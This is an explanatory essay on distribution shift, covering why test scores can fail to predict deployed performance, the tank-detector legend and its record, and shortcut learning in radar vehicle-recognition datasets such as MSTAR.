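# When test data and deployment data differ: why test scores fail to predict how a system performs in use

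## What a test score does and does not say about later use

A machine-learning model is a program that learns its behaviour from examples. A spam filter learns from emails that people have already sorted into spam and ordinary mail, and a diagnostic model learns from scans with known diagnoses. Before putting a model to use, developers usually estimate how often it will be wrong by running it on a test set, a batch of labelled examples that they keep out of training and use only to measure performance. If a filter misjudges 300 of 10,000 test emails, its test error is 3%.

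The people who rely on the filter care about how often it will misjudge the mail that arrives after they install it. The error rate on the test matches this rate when the later mail resembles the test mail. But the later mail often differs, because spammers may change their wording or the developers may have gathered test emails that were easier to classify than real ones. Researchers call any such difference distribution shift, or dataset shift, and have studied it in medicine, credit scoring, spam filtering and, lately, the safety testing of language models.

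### Two error rates, one measurement

Let P, the test distribution, stand for the population and conditions that the test examples came from. Let Q, the deployment distribution, stand for the population and conditions that the system meets in use. Every example is a pair (x, y), where x is the input (the text of an email) and y is the right answer (spam or not). A finished classifier f then has two error rates:

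error under P = the probability that f(x) ≠ y when (x, y) comes from P

error under Q = the probability that f(x) ≠ y when (x, y) comes from Q

Nobody can observe either rate directly, but a test set gives an estimate of the error under P, and statisticians know very well how good that estimate is. Langford (2005), in *Tutorial on Practical Prediction Theory for Classification*, treats each test example as the toss of a biased coin, with the unknown error rate as the bias. The number of errors in m independent tosses follows a binomial distribution, so one can work backwards from the errors counted to the range of true rates that could plausibly have produced them. A handy approximation, which goes back to Hoeffding in 1963, is that with probability at least 1 − δ

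| error under P − test error | ≤ √( ln(2/δ) / 2m ).

For 10,000 test examples and 95% confidence, m is 10,000 and δ is 0.05. The logarithm of 40 is about 3.69, and dividing by 20,000 and taking the square root gives a margin of 0.0136. A test error of 3% therefore gives an interval of about 1.6% to 4.4% for the error under P. To halve that margin, the developers need four times as many examples. Small test sets give wide intervals. Langford's example is a rain forecaster that errs on 38 days out of 100, for which the formula gives a 90% interval from 26% to 50%. An exact binomial calculation narrows it to between 30% and 47%. Dive into Deep Learning's *Generalization in Classification*, a chapter of an online textbook, points out that many popular test sets have 10,000 examples, yet thousands of papers a year present gains of a percentage point or less as important.

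The guarantee covers only one classifier, which the developers must choose before they look at the test set. If they try twenty models on the same examples, each with a 5% chance of a misleading score, they can no longer be confident that none of the scores is misleading. A model they design after seeing an earlier model's score is also no longer independent of the test set. Heavy reuse of a test set therefore makes estimates of the error under P less reliable, which is a separate problem from deployment data that differ from P.

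The other condition, that the examples are drawn independently from the distribution in question, matters more here. Langford calls it the "only unverifiable assumption" in the theory. The derivation does not involve Q, so even if ten million test examples shrank the margin around the error under P to about 0.04 of a percentage point, the error under Q could still be anything from 0 to 100%.

Predicting performance in deployment from a test score requires an assumption about how the test distribution P and the deployment distribution Q are related, and the test data alone cannot supply it. Dive into Deep Learning's *Environment and Distribution Shift* describes a hypothetical classifier for photographs of cats and dogs, where the photographs stay exactly the same but all the labels swap. A classifier with 3% error before the swap has 97% error after it, and no number of earlier photographs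 could have made the swap predictable.

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) calls this a linking assumption and shows that it can be a large one. The paper concerns tests in which evaluators send a language model harmful requests and count its failures. It compares the prompts in two public benchmarks with 9,089 queries from a collection of real chatbot conversations. On a measure of shared vocabulary, the benchmark prompts score 0.18 for similarity to one another and 0.057 for similarity to the real queries. Someone who treats a clean benchmark result as a promise about everyday use is therefore assuming quite a lot. The benchmarks may still be useful, since the conversations were mostly ordinary use and actual attackers' prompts could be much closer to the benchmark prompts.

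### Why a random split inherits the faults of its collection

Developers make most test sets by shuffling one body of data and setting part of it aside as a held-out split. The training and test data therefore come from the same distribution and share any peculiarities of the collection. If every photograph came from one camera, for example, a model that relies on that camera's quirks can still score well on the held-out photographs.

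*Environment and Distribution Shift* gives an example from its writers' own experience. A startup wanted a blood test for a disease that mostly affects older men. Patients' blood was easy to get, but healthy older men had little reason to give any, so the company collected its healthy samples from students on a university campus. A classifier could have separated the two groups almost perfectly, because they differed in age, hormone levels, diet, exercise and drinking. Testing on a random split would have confirmed the near-perfect score, because the held-out healthy samples would also have come from students. The data contained almost no information about how to tell sick older men from healthy older men, which was the real task, and the company lost a significant sum.

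A simple way to expose part of the problem is to hold out a whole source instead of a random sample. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) does this for classifiers that detect malicious prompts, using training data pooled from several public datasets. It reports AUC, the chance that a model scores a random positive case above a random negative one (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). One representative classifier reached 0.997 on ordinary held-out examples, but 0.912 when entire datasets were left out one at a time and used as the test. It ranked about 0.3% of pairs wrongly on the usual test and almost 9% on the harder one. Even the harder test uses a public dataset as a stand-in for Q.

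### Covariate, label and concept shift

If P and Q can differ in any way, we can say nothing useful about the gap. Researchers have made progress by naming restricted ways in which they can differ. A joint distribution over inputs and answers can be split into two factors in two ways. One is the probability of each input times the probability of each answer given that input. The other is the probability of each answer times the probability of each input given that answer. Three kinds of shift come from holding one factor fixed while the other changes.

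- Covariate shift: the mix of inputs changes, while the right answer for a given input stays the same. After a public smoking ban fewer people smoke heavily, but the risk of lung cancer for a person with given habits is what it was.
- Label shift: the share of each class changes, while each class looks the same as before. In a flu outbreak more patients have flu, but flu produces the same symptoms.
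- Concept shift: the right answer for a given input changes. Psychiatrists revise the criteria for a disorder, and the same patient now gets a different diagnosis.

The smoking example is from Amos Storkey, who wrote the opening chapter of *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning* (Quiñonero-Candela, Sugiyama and colleagues, 2009), the book that gave the field much of its vocabulary. The book defines dataset shift as any difference in the joint distribution of inputs and outputs between the training stage and the test stage. It followed a 2006 workshop at the Neural Information Processing Systems conference on learning "when test and training inputs have different distributions". Storkey credits the older term covariate shift to a 2000 paper by Shimodaira. He used the term prior probability shift for what is now usually called label shift.

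Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues (2012) surveyed the literature in *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification* and found contradictory definitions of covariate shift. Several require the relation between input and answer to stay fixed, while another requires it to change. The survey proposed standard definitions, close to the ones above, but it defines prior probability shift inconsistently. Its formal definition holds the appearance of each class fixed, while the list in its conclusion holds the answer for each input fixed. It is therefore safer to rely on a paper's formula than on the name it uses. The term "test data" can also mislead, because in these works it often means the data a system meets in deployment.

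The difference between covariate shift and label shift affects what a model should predict. In a flu outbreak, which is an example of label shift, the disease causes the same symptoms as before, but a patient with a cough is more likely to have flu than a patient with the same cough was last month. Under covariate shift, the probability of flu given that cough would stay the same. Moreno-Torres and colleagues therefore base the choice between the two on the direction of cause. They treat label shift as the natural assumption where the answer causes the inputs, as diseases cause symptoms, and covariate shift as the natural assumption where the inputs determine the answer, as they take a cardholder's behaviour to determine whether there is fraud.

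Under covariate shift, the mix of inputs changes but the relation between input and answer stays the same. Storkey argues that a model with the correct probabilities for every input needs no revision in this case, but its average error can still rise a great deal. Moreno-Torres and colleagues give a toy example with a single numerical input, where the answer is nearly certain far from zero and either answer is equally likely at zero. The training inputs cluster around −2 and 2, and the later inputs around −1 and 1. Calculated from their formulas, the error of the best possible classifier rises from about 0.5% to about 6%, only because more of the cases are now hard. Real models can do worse than that, because they also tend to be least accurate on the kinds of input that were rarest in training.

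Concept shift is the nastiest of the three, because the inputs may look exactly as before. Only fresh labels will reveal it.

### One detector, two base rates

Label shift can make a system much less useful even when its error rates on positive and negative cases have not changed. Suppose a detector has 90% sensitivity (it raises an alarm on 90% of positive cases) and a 5% false-positive rate (it raises an alarm on 5% of negative cases). Its developers tested it on data in which half the cases were positive, but in use the base rate, the share of cases that are positive, is 1%. The counts for 10,000 cases in each setting are as follows.

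| | Half the cases positive | 1% of cases positive |
|---|---|---|
| Positive cases | 5,000 | 100 |
| Correct alarms | 4,500 | 90 |
| False alarms | 250 | 495 |
| Precision (share of alarms that are correct) | 94.7% | 15.4% |
| Accuracy (share of all cases judged correctly) | 92.5% | 94.95% |

On the test data about one alarm in nineteen is false. In use more than five in six are, and whoever has to follow up the alarms will soon stop trusting them. The detector treats each kind of case exactly as it did before. There are simply 9,900 negatives now, and 5% of 9,900 is a far bigger number than 90% of 100. In general, for base rate b, sensitivity s and false-positive rate r,

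precision = s·b / ( s·b + r·(1 − b) ).

The figure in the accuracy row goes up because negatives are the easier cases for this detector and there are more of them. A detector that never raised an alarm would have even higher accuracy, at 99%. AUC would not change, because it compares a random positive with a random negative, regardless of how many there are of each. A report can therefore include an excellent and correct AUC for a system whose alarms are mostly wrong.

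Balanced test sets are common because, when one class is rare, a natural sample with enough rare cases may be too big to handle. Developers therefore discard most of the common cases, which Storkey describes as dataset shift by design. This is the most manageable kind of shift, since anyone who knows the new base rate can put it into the formula. However, the formula assumes that sensitivity and the false-positive rate stay the same. If the positives in a screening programme are milder cases than those in the test set, sensitivity will fall and 15.4% will be too optimistic.

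### How the gap arises

The three kinds of shift describe what form a difference takes but not what caused it, and Moreno-Torres and colleagues warn against confusing the two. There are roughly three causes, and any of them can produce any kind of shift.

Sometimes developers cannot get the data they need. A lender learns whether applicants repay only if it grants them loans, so it has no outcomes for the people it refused and cannot use them to train or test a new model that might accept some of them. Reweighting the recorded cases cannot make up for a kind of case that had no chance of entering the data. At other times, the outcome itself is unavailable. Months before an election, a pollster cannot record votes not yet cast, and instead asks how people would vote today. *External Validity*, a short essay on why models degrade after launch, uses polls as an example of a target that is only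 a proxy for the thing of interest. Collecting more answers to the same question would not close the gap between how people say they would vote today and how they eventually vote.

Collection bias occurs when suitable data existed but the way of gathering them introduced a pattern of its own. In one of Storkey's examples, measuring the speed of cars as they pass a fixed point on a motorway over-represents fast drivers, because more of them pass in a given time. In another, discarding illegible characters from a handwriting dataset removes more of some letters than others and makes the test easier than reading real mail. Moreno-Torres and colleagues relate the type of shift to the chance that a given case gets into the dataset. If that chance is the same for every case, there is no shift. If it depends only on the input, it can produce covariate shift, and if it depends only on the class,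 it can produce label shift, as in the balanced sets above. If it depends on both, any kind of shift is possible. Collection bias is also a common source of shortcuts, which are cues that predict the label in the collected data but not in use.

The third route is change after deployment. It matters whether the change is related to the system, and much of it is not. *Environment and Distribution Shift* mentions an advertising model that predates the iPad, a shop's recommender that keeps offering Santa hats after Christmas, and traffic cameras whose lenses slowly wear. These changes would have happened even if nobody had built a model, and past data often give some idea of how quickly they happen.

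Other changes are responses to the system. Spammers, for example, study what a filter blocks and write something else. They are adaptive adversaries, people who change their behaviour because of the deployed model. People who respond need not be malicious. The same chapter imagines a lender whose model finds that applicants in Oxford shoes repay more often than applicants in sneakers. Once the lender acts on this, applicants notice and soon all wear Oxfords, without becoming any more likely to repay. Data from before deployment cannot contain reactions to deployment, so even flawless data collection would not have shown the developers these changes. Moreno-Torres and colleagues add that an adversary can cause any kind of shift, since it can look for whatever the model gets wrong.

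A test set can represent its intended use well when developers draw it and stop doing so later, even if nobody has made an error. The score remains correct for P. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) argues that writing down a distribution does not establish that future cases will follow it, and that evaluators should give some reason for thinking they will. In *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation*, Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026) discuss automated driving, where a safety record comes from particular roads, weather and traffic. They hold that anyone who quotes the record should state those conditions as part of the claim and provide further evidence before extending it to other conditions. By the same reasoning, anyone who reports a test score should give the dates of the test data.

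## The story of the tank detector and the record behind it

The best-known example of a misleading test score is the story of the tank detector. Jeff Kaufman's *Detecting Tanks* (2015) gives the usual version. The US Army wanted a neural network, a program whose many connections change during training, that could spot camouflaged tanks. Researchers took 100 photographs of tanks among trees and 100 of trees alone. They trained the network on half of each group, and it then sorted all 100 unseen photographs correctly. The researchers handed the network to the Pentagon, which tested it on its own photographs and found that it did no better than chance. Eventually someone noticed that the researchers had photographed the tanks on cloudy days and the empty forest on sunny days, so the network had learned to recognise the weather instead of the tanks.

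The researchers' statistics in this story were sound. A network that had memorised its 100 training pictures would have had to guess at the other 100, with about a 1 in 10³⁰ chance of getting them all right. A network with a true error rate of 3% would classify 100 photographs without an error less than 5% of the time. The researchers could therefore be fairly confident that the error rate was below 3% on photographs like the ones they had collected, and they would have been right. The Pentagon's photographs were different because the weather in them was unrelated to whether a tank was present.

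### The versions disagree

Gwern Branwen, who writes research essays online, searched for the original project and collected about two dozen versions of the story in *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, which differ on most details. Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus, who published the story in 1992, say the tanks were photographed in sunshine and the empty woods under cloud, and date the project to the early days of the perceptron, a simple neural network from around 1960. Neil Fraser's 1998 version reverses the weather and moves the project to the 1980s. Notes for a 2002 lecture at Rice University set the story in the Gulf War, where the network is supposed to tell friendly tanks from enemy ones but instead separates flattering publicity shots from blurry spy photographs.

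Some versions don't involve clouds. In Blay Whitby's, from a 2012 beginner's guide to AI, the photographer takes pictures of the range with tanks in the morning and without them after lunch, so the angle of the shadows distinguishes the two sets of photos. The AI pioneer Marvin Minsky said in 2011 that somebody had developed two rolls of film differently and one set of pictures came out darker. Chris Brew remembers hearing a version about pigeons in 1984.

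The versions differ just as much on when the failure is discovered. In Minsky's version, the researchers find out within hours. In Gordon Rugg's 2007 statistics book, the network fails in front of the military audience that the researchers hoped would fund them. In the Rice notes, the network is already steering armed vehicles, which do nothing on sunny days and fire wildly on hazy ones.

Branwen also points out that the versions do not all describe the same error. In a few, the network fails as soon as it is tested on new photographs. That would be overfitting, in which a model fits accidents of its training examples, and a held-out split is designed to catch it. The usual version is more troubling because the held-out photographs have the same fault as the training ones, so the network passes the test.

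### What the record contains

The closest match to the legend in the published record is a project at the Philco Corporation in Pennsylvania. *Recognition System Design by Statistical Analysis* (Kanal and Randall, 1964) describes a two-level method for finding complex targets in aerial photographs. The first level made many small decisions about local areas of the picture, and the second combined them into a final decision. Branwen read the paper and reports that the number of images is similar to the number in the legend and that the paper mentions no failure. Laveen Kanal recalled the work in 1991 as a success. By his account, the tank recogniser worked well enough that the Army agency funding it classified the final reports. The agency then moved the team's promised funding to a group working on an optical method, and the team could not publish its results.

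In a 1968 paper by Harley, Kanal and Randall, which Ashok Agrawala reprinted in *Machine Recognition of Patterns* (1977), the same group later explained what an Army system would have to achieve. The machine was to screen reconnaissance photographs and pass the promising ones to a human interpreter. It had to check each of the million picture elements in a frame for 100 kinds of target in 60 orientations, which makes six billion chances of a false alarm per frame. The group wanted no more than one false alarm in 100 frames, so the probability of a false alarm on each decision had to be less than two in a trillion. They remarked that many papers in the field treated 80 or 90% accuracy as very good. Given this reasoning, they were unlikely to take a perfect score on 100 photographs as proof that their system worked.

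A remark by Edward Fredkin, a computer scientist who ran an imaging company in Los Angeles in the early 1960s, may have started the legend. In a 2013 email to the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, which Branwen quotes, Fredkin recalled a talk in Los Angeles about half a century earlier, in which the speaker showed how a "random net" could learn to detect tanks in a picture of a field. Fredkin said afterwards that the picture with tanks was obviously taken on a sunny day and the one without them on a cloudy day, so the net might only have learned to tell bright from dim. He does not say that anyone checked. Branwen supposes that listeners repeated this good objection until people took it for a finding, and that later tellers invented the missing details, such as how the researchers found out.

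The story was circulating by November 1991, when the television series *The Machine That Changed the World* included a similar one. In their 1992 article, Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus call it "the legend of one of connectionism's first applications" (connectionism is the study of neural networks). Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher and well-known critic of AI, also told it that year in his book *What Computers Still Can't Do*. Kaufman noticed that the book's wording is almost identical but omits "the legend of". Neither text gives a source. Later writers who cite anything tend to cite Dreyfus or someone equally recent.

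### Why Branwen calls it a legend

Branwen doubts the story mainly because of this missing source. When a popular story distorts a real event, a patient search usually turns up some obscure document behind it. Here only retellings have been found, and many of the people retelling the story say it may be apocryphal. Branwen's second reason is that the versions contradict each other. The story also has the usual features of an urban legend: a respected institution, a humiliating twist, a clear moral and no named witness. Kaufman adds that nobody from the supposed project has ever come forward, and that the story is suspicious because it lets listeners feel cleverer than the experts of the day.

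There is also a technical reason to doubt that the failure happened in the Philco project. Branwen found that the team's preliminary work applied a Laplacian to the photographs, an operation that compares each point with its neighbours. In its simplest form, it multiplies a pixel's brightness by four and subtracts the brightness of the four pixels around it, so brightening every pixel by the same amount does not change the result. The team wrote that this "eliminates absolute brightness scale", so a recogniser working on the processed pictures could not have used overall brightness in the way Fredkin suggested. Branwen adds that the planes seem to have flown too low for clouds to appear in the pictures, and that the lighting looks similar throughout.

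This argument is good against brightness but weaker against weather in general. Strong sun casts sharp shadows, whose edges survive a Laplacian. Sunlight also tends to multiply brightness instead of adding a constant, which increases the differences between neighbouring pixels. A shadow cue like the one in Whitby's version could therefore have survived the processing, although nothing suggests it did.

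The link between Fredkin's talk and Philco is also a guess. Fredkin remembered a random net that someone had trained, whereas Kanal said that his team calculated its weights statistically and did not train them by repeated adjustment. Philco's project was also not the only attempt to make a machine recognise tanks. *Analysis of Prenormalization Techniques for Imagery Screening* (1966), a contractor's report that the CIA released in 2005, describes a trainable program tested on aerial images of tanks, aircraft, bridges and road junctions. It probably came too late to be the work that Fredkin heard about. The report does not establish that there was a second Army project, and Branwen argues that if the Army had run many others of this kind, declassified reports of them should have surfaced by now. The identification of Philco therefore seems less secure than the broader conclusion that nobody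 has produced evidence of a tank detector that failed because of the weather.

The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of things that have gone wrong with AI systems, still lists the story as an incident called "Image Classification of Battle Tanks". Its *Report 422* on the incident is an extract from Branwen's essay.

### How a brightness rule passes a fair test

The mechanism in the story is real, whether or not the army ever met it. Suppose a rule answers "tank" for every dark photograph and "no tank" for every bright one. Let c be the share of tank photographs that are cloudy and s the share of the other photographs that are sunny. If the two classes are the same size,

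accuracy of the brightness rule = (c + s) / 2.

In the legend, c and s are both 1, so the rule scores 100% on both the training half and the held-out half. When weather is independent of tanks, the two classes have the same share of cloudy pictures, so s equals 1 − c and the accuracy is 50% however often it is cloudy.

The brightness rule can score best even if the match is imperfect. The following table compares it with a hypothetical rule that looks for the outline of a tank and is right 85% of the time in any weather.

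| Weather in the photographs | Brightness rule | Outline rule |
|---|---|---|
| All tank pictures cloudy, all others sunny | 100% | 85% |
| 90% of tank pictures cloudy, 90% of others sunny | 90% | 85% |
| Weather independent of tanks | 50% | 85% |
| All tank pictures sunny, all others cloudy | 0% | 85% |

If brightness matches the label in 90% of the photos, training that minimises errors favours brightness over outlines. A model that relies on brightness also scores higher on a held-out split from the same collection than one that relies on outlines, so developers who used that split to choose between them would pick the one that is useless in the field. Researchers now call relying on such a cue shortcut learning, a term that Robert Geirhos and others popularised in 2020.

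The kind of shift in the tank story depends on what counts as the input. If the input is the whole photograph, it is covariate shift, because a picture of a tank shows a tank in any weather and only the mix of pictures has changed. If the input is brightness alone, which is all this rule uses, it is concept shift, because a dark picture always meant a tank in the collection but means one only half the time in use. In the legend's extreme form, reweighting could not have helped, since the collection had no pictures of tanks in sunshine.

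### Crossing and randomising the collection

If the researchers had suspected the weather, they could have exposed the brightness rule by photographing both tanks and empty forest in both sunny and cloudy weather. On a test set with 25 pictures of each combination, the rule would score 50%, getting every cloudy tank and sunny forest right and every sunny tank and cloudy forest wrong. If the training set were balanced in the same way, brightness would no longer help the detector tell the two classes apart.

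Even when a collection is badly unbalanced, the photographs that break the usual pattern can reveal that a model is relying on brightness. If the weather matches the pattern in 90% of cases, a held-out half of 100 photographs contains about five sunny tanks and five cloudy forests. The brightness rule gets all ten wrong but still scores 90% overall. A model that is right 85% of the time in any weather would almost never miss all ten, so scoring them separately can reveal a problem that the overall score does not show.

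Crossing requires somebody to think of the weather beforehand. Randomising the order of collection also protects against cues that nobody has thought of. An army could toss a coin each morning to decide whether the tanks drive onto the range that day. A random split is different because it shuffles the photographs after they have been taken, when the weather is already in them.

The number of separate days matters more than the number of photographs. If all the tank pictures come from one day and all the others from another, 200 photographs contain only two observations of the weather. If half of all days are cloudy and each day's weather is independent, the two days will differ half the time, giving a perfect match between weather and label by chance. With five days for each class, that chance falls to 1 in 512. Partial matches are still possible, but they tend to be weaker with more days.

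### Dietterich's insects

Branwen quotes the machine-learning researcher Thomas Dietterich describing how he made almost exactly the mistake in the legend. His project aimed to recognise 54 classes of insects from photographs. The specimens were in vials, stored in boxes sorted by class. The students he hired to take the pictures worked through one box at a time, so each class had its own photography session. Bubbles formed in the alcohol around the insects and looked different on different days.

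The classifier performed surprisingly well, but a saliency map, which marks the parts of an image that most influence a classification, showed that it was using the bubbles and ignoring the insects. Dietterich called this "the oldest mistake in the book (even if it was apocryphal)" and advised always randomising, even without knowing what one is controlling for. Drawing the vials in random order would have required some extra walking by the students but would have broken the link between class and day.

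This example is better than the tank story because the person responsible tells it, the cause is ordinary, and one can see how a careful team would make the same mistake. It also shows that a good score gives no reason to look for a problem. The score on photographs from the same sessions could not have revealed the bubbles, and finding them took a different kind of check.

### Does the legend exaggerate the danger?

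Branwen thinks that people should stop telling the tank story, partly because it is probably false and partly because it makes biased data look like a bigger problem than it is. The essay argues that a network of the kind used in 2017 would be unlikely to classify photographs by their overall brightness. Developers commonly standardise the pixel values, which tends to remove differences in brightness, and train on randomly brightened or darkened copies. The usual image networks respond more readily to edges and shapes than to average brightness, and most are first trained on a million or more varied photographs. Developers can also check which parts of a picture the network relies on.

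These are good reasons to doubt that the brightness failure would happen again, but most of them apply only to brightness. Bubbles have edges and shapes, so a network that is good at detecting edges and shapes may be even better at using bubbles. The only precaution on the list that caught Dietterich's problem is for someone to check which parts of the picture the network relies on.

Branwen's broader claim is that networks routinely work in settings quite unlike their training data, and that if biased collections often made deployed systems useless, people would have plenty of true stories to tell. The essay does list several true or possible ones. In a 2017 competition to identify fish from photographs, a standard network did very well at first and then failed on the organisers' validation set, because the particular boat in the picture had been enough to predict the species. Dan Piponi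 described an X-ray model from his own work that recognised the hospital. In the Second World War, the Soviet army used its own tanks to train dogs to attack tanks. In battle the dogs sought out Soviet tanks, probably because they knew the smell of the fuel, although this was only one of several reasons the programme failed. One can add radar images of military vehicles, where the background can reveal the class.

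Some of the other cases are less clear than they look. Press reports about a skin-cancer classifier said that it treated rulers in photographs as a sign of malignancy, because dermatologists measure the lesions that worry them. Branwen reasonably objects that dermatologists will go on doing this, so the ruler may remain informative in use. Relying on it becomes harmful only where that habit changes, for example if patients start photographing harmless moles beside a ruler. Another popular example is the network that told wolves from dogs by the snow in the background. Researchers trained it badly on purpose, to see whether people could spot the flaw with the help of an explanation tool, but at least one later writer has described the flaw as an accident.

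Branwen says that ordinary held-out data caught most of the real cases, so they are arguably not tank stories. The fish competition does not really support this, because a validation set on which recognising the boat no longer helps is much closer to the Pentagon's new photographs than to the researchers' held-out half. Branwen also suggests that the problem tends to limit itself, because a deployed system's mistakes become new training examples. This requires someone to discover the mistake and record the right answer. An army may learn of a false alarm when a human looks at the photograph, but it may have no record of a tank that the detector missed.

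A list of anecdotes cannot show how common the problem is, because it leaves out both the projects that went well and the failures that nobody noticed or wanted to publish. Comparisons across datasets are better evidence, and they support Branwen on one important point, that performance usually falls without collapsing. Torralba and Efros found in 2011 that a car recogniser trained on one image collection dropped from 57% accuracy to 36% on cars from another. Branwen takes comfort that none of their results came close to zero. The malicious-prompt classifier in *When Benchmarks Lie* also got worse on unseen datasets but still worked.

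A partial loss like this is in one respect worse than the failure in the legend, because it is harder to notice. In the story, the Pentagon needed only a few new photographs to see that its detector did no better than chance. A detector that still finds most of the tanks can stay in service for a long time before anyone compares its results with the test score used to sell it.

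## Radar images of military vehicles, and data that cannot be collected in advance

A real collection of military images has much the same fault as the tank detector in the legend, which nobody has found. MSTAR (Moving and Stationary Target Acquisition and Recognition) is a public set of radar images of ten types of military vehicle, including two tanks, several armoured personnel carriers, a truck and a bulldozer. Sandia National Laboratory collected the images in the 1990s for a programme of the US Air Force and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. They have been the main benchmark for programs that recognise vehicles by radar ever since.

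The images come from synthetic aperture radar (SAR), which combines the echoes of many pulses sent from a moving aircraft into one detailed image. SAR works at night and through cloud. Each MSTAR image shows a bright vehicle near the centre, a shadow behind it where the radar could not reach the ground, and a wide margin of speckled ground, which radar engineers call clutter.

In the standard test, researchers train a program on pictures taken with the radar pointing 17° below the horizontal, then test it on pictures taken at 15°. *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?* (Shaya, 2026) reports that recent networks get about 99% of the test pictures right. The test is easier than the change of angle suggests. On flat ground, a vehicle 2.5 metres high casts a radar shadow about 8.2 metres long at 17° and 9.3 metres long at 15°, but otherwise the vehicle and its surroundings look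 much the same.

### Why the grass gives the vehicle away

The MSTAR team often recorded all the images of one vehicle type against the same background, according to *Learning Invariant Representation via Contrastive Feature Alignment* (Peng, Xie and colleagues, 2023). The whole site was flat grassland, but *Discovering and Explaining the Non-Causality of Deep Learning in SAR ATR* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2023) points out that the height, density and moisture of vegetation affect how it scatters radar. One patch of grass is therefore slightly brighter than another or has a different texture. If each vehicle type stays on its own patch, the type can be predicted from the background.

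Li and colleagues measured the difference in brightness with the signal-to-clutter ratio, in decibels:

SCR = 20 log₁₀ ( average brightness of the vehicle / average brightness of the clutter ).

The researchers found that the signal-to-clutter ratio varied from one vehicle type to another in much the same way in the training and test pictures, so a network could use it as a cue in both. They then rescaled the clutter at random so that every picture's ratio fell within the same 3-decibel range. This made the networks rely less on the clutter, but the larger ones still used its texture, which rescaling does not change.

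The same team estimated how much each part of the image contributed to a network's score for the correct vehicle. They used Shapley values, which average the effect of adding one part to every combination of the other parts. Clutter's share ranged from 27% to 50% across eight networks. The network with the 50% share had the highest test accuracy, at 98.2%.

### Hiding the vehicle or the background

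In 2004 Schumacher and Rosenbach compared results on the MSTAR radar images with results on another set, from the British company QinetiQ. According to Shaya, that study and a 2005 follow-up by Schumacher and Schiller showed that several recognition methods scored well by exploiting background clutter that was identical in the training and test images. The researchers warned against expecting MSTAR results to hold in real conditions. In 2018 Zhou and others trained a network on MSTAR clutter alone, without any vehicle or shadow. Peng and colleagues report that the network still identified the missing vehicle's type correctly more than 40% of the time, compared with about 10% for guessing among ten types.

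Zhou's experiment shows that the clutter contains usable information, but it doesn't show whether a network trained on whole pictures uses it. Belloni, Aouf and colleagues tested this in *Explainability of Deep SAR ATR Through Feature Analysis* (2021) by training a network on whole MSTAR pictures and then blacking out parts of the test pictures. The network's accuracy was 98% with nothing hidden, 33% with the clutter hidden, and 27% with the vehicle hidden.

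The averages combine very different results for individual vehicles. The network recognised 99% of the ZSU anti-aircraft vehicles from the vehicle alone, with everything else black, and 88% of the BRDM armoured vehicles with the vehicle blacked out. It correctly labelled 97% of the ZIL trucks from clutter alone, although Belloni and colleagues suspect that it may have answered "ZIL" whenever it was unsure.

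The 33% probably exaggerates the network's dependence on clutter, because the network had not been trained on pictures with large black areas and might have done badly on them anyway. In a test closer to real use, Peng and colleagues replaced the clutter around each vehicle with real ground from elsewhere in the MSTAR data, recorded by the same sensor. Six networks that scored between 96% and 98% on the ordinary test lost between 48 and 73 percentage points. Blacking out the clutter lowered every network's score even more. The black areas therefore do some of the damage, but unfamiliar ground alone is enough to make the networks unreliable.

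Peng and colleagues also largely fixed the fault. They trained the networks on extra copies of each picture with the clutter blanked out or replaced by random noise, and penalised them for responding differently to the copies. The networks then lost at most 5 points of accuracy when the clutter was replaced with other real clutter, and at most 1.3 points on the ordinary test. This worked because the team already knew the clutter was the problem and had outlines of the vehicles, so they could change the background and keep the rest.

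### A newer collection with the same shortcut

ATRNet-STAR, a much larger public set, was designed to avoid MSTAR's single grass field. It contains pictures of 40 types of civilian vehicle in five scenes, at viewing angles of 15°, 30°, 45° and 60°. The public release has 97,375 different pictures, and its standard split randomly assigns 70% of them to training and 30% to testing.

Shaya applied the same controls to both collections, using a modern network first trained on ordinary photographs. Unlike Belloni and colleagues, Shaya trained a separate network on each kind of masked picture, so that the black areas appeared in both training and test. Each figure is an average over three training runs.

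| What the network saw | MSTAR | ATRNet-STAR, random split | ATRNet-STAR, new scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole picture | 99.1% | 90.8% | 22.8% |
| Background only | 73.3% | 63.3% | 6.9% |
| Vehicle and the ground close to it | 98.5% | 87.3% | 30.8% |
| Guessing | 10% | 2.5% | 2.5% |

In the background-only test on MSTAR, the network received only a 16-pixel-wide frame from the edge of each picture, and it still identified the vehicle 73% of the time. The third row shows that the vehicle and the ground next to it are enough for a nearly perfect score. But a network that receives the whole picture can reach its 99% without learning to rely on the vehicle or the ground next to it.

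Collecting pictures in five scenes did not remove the shortcut from ATRNet-STAR, because a random split puts pictures from every scene in both the training and test sets. Shaya notes that pictures of one vehicle from neighbouring directions are almost duplicates, and a random split puts those in both sets too. To check whether the black squares revealed the answer, Shaya trained another network on the position of the square alone. It scored 5.2%, slightly better than guessing.

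The last column of the table comes from a second official split, in which the network is trained on sandstone and bare soil scenes and tested on factory, urban and woodland scenes. It got 96.8% right on held-back pictures from the training scenes but only 22.8% on the new ones. Hiding the background raised the second figure to 30.8%, so the background had caused some of the errors, but this recovers only 8 of the 74 points lost. The background may account for some of the rest as well, since the square left visible was 80 pixels wide and a typical vehicle about 45, which left some ground in view. But the vehicles themselves probably also look different on radar when they stand among buildings or trees.

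Shaya tested whether more training on radar images would help a network learn to recognize the vehicle itself, using SARATR-X, a model that its developers had first trained to fill in hidden parts of about 180,000 SAR images. On whole pictures from the two standard tests, SARATR-X scored about the same as the network trained on photographs. On backgrounds alone it scored 4 to 6 points higher, so it had learned more from the clutter, a difference the usual score did not show. It also did worse than the other network on new scenes, scoring 16.8%, although ATRNet-STAR's published results rank the two in the opposite order.

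### A region with no examples

Peng and colleagues could repair the MSTAR networks because they had images of every vehicle, but armies often have no images of what they want to recognise. Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* notes that it is easier to film pedestrians and streetlights from many angles than Chinese or Russian surface-to-air missiles. An army may also have plenty of overhead imagery but very little from other angles, because nobody needed those angles when the images were taken. A new sensor has no archive, and nobody can collect images of a war before it starts.

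More data of the old kind does not help here. Let u be the share of cases in use that belong to kinds absent from the collection. Let a be the error rate on the kinds it covers and b the error rate on the absent kinds. Then

error under Q = (1 − u)·a + u·b.

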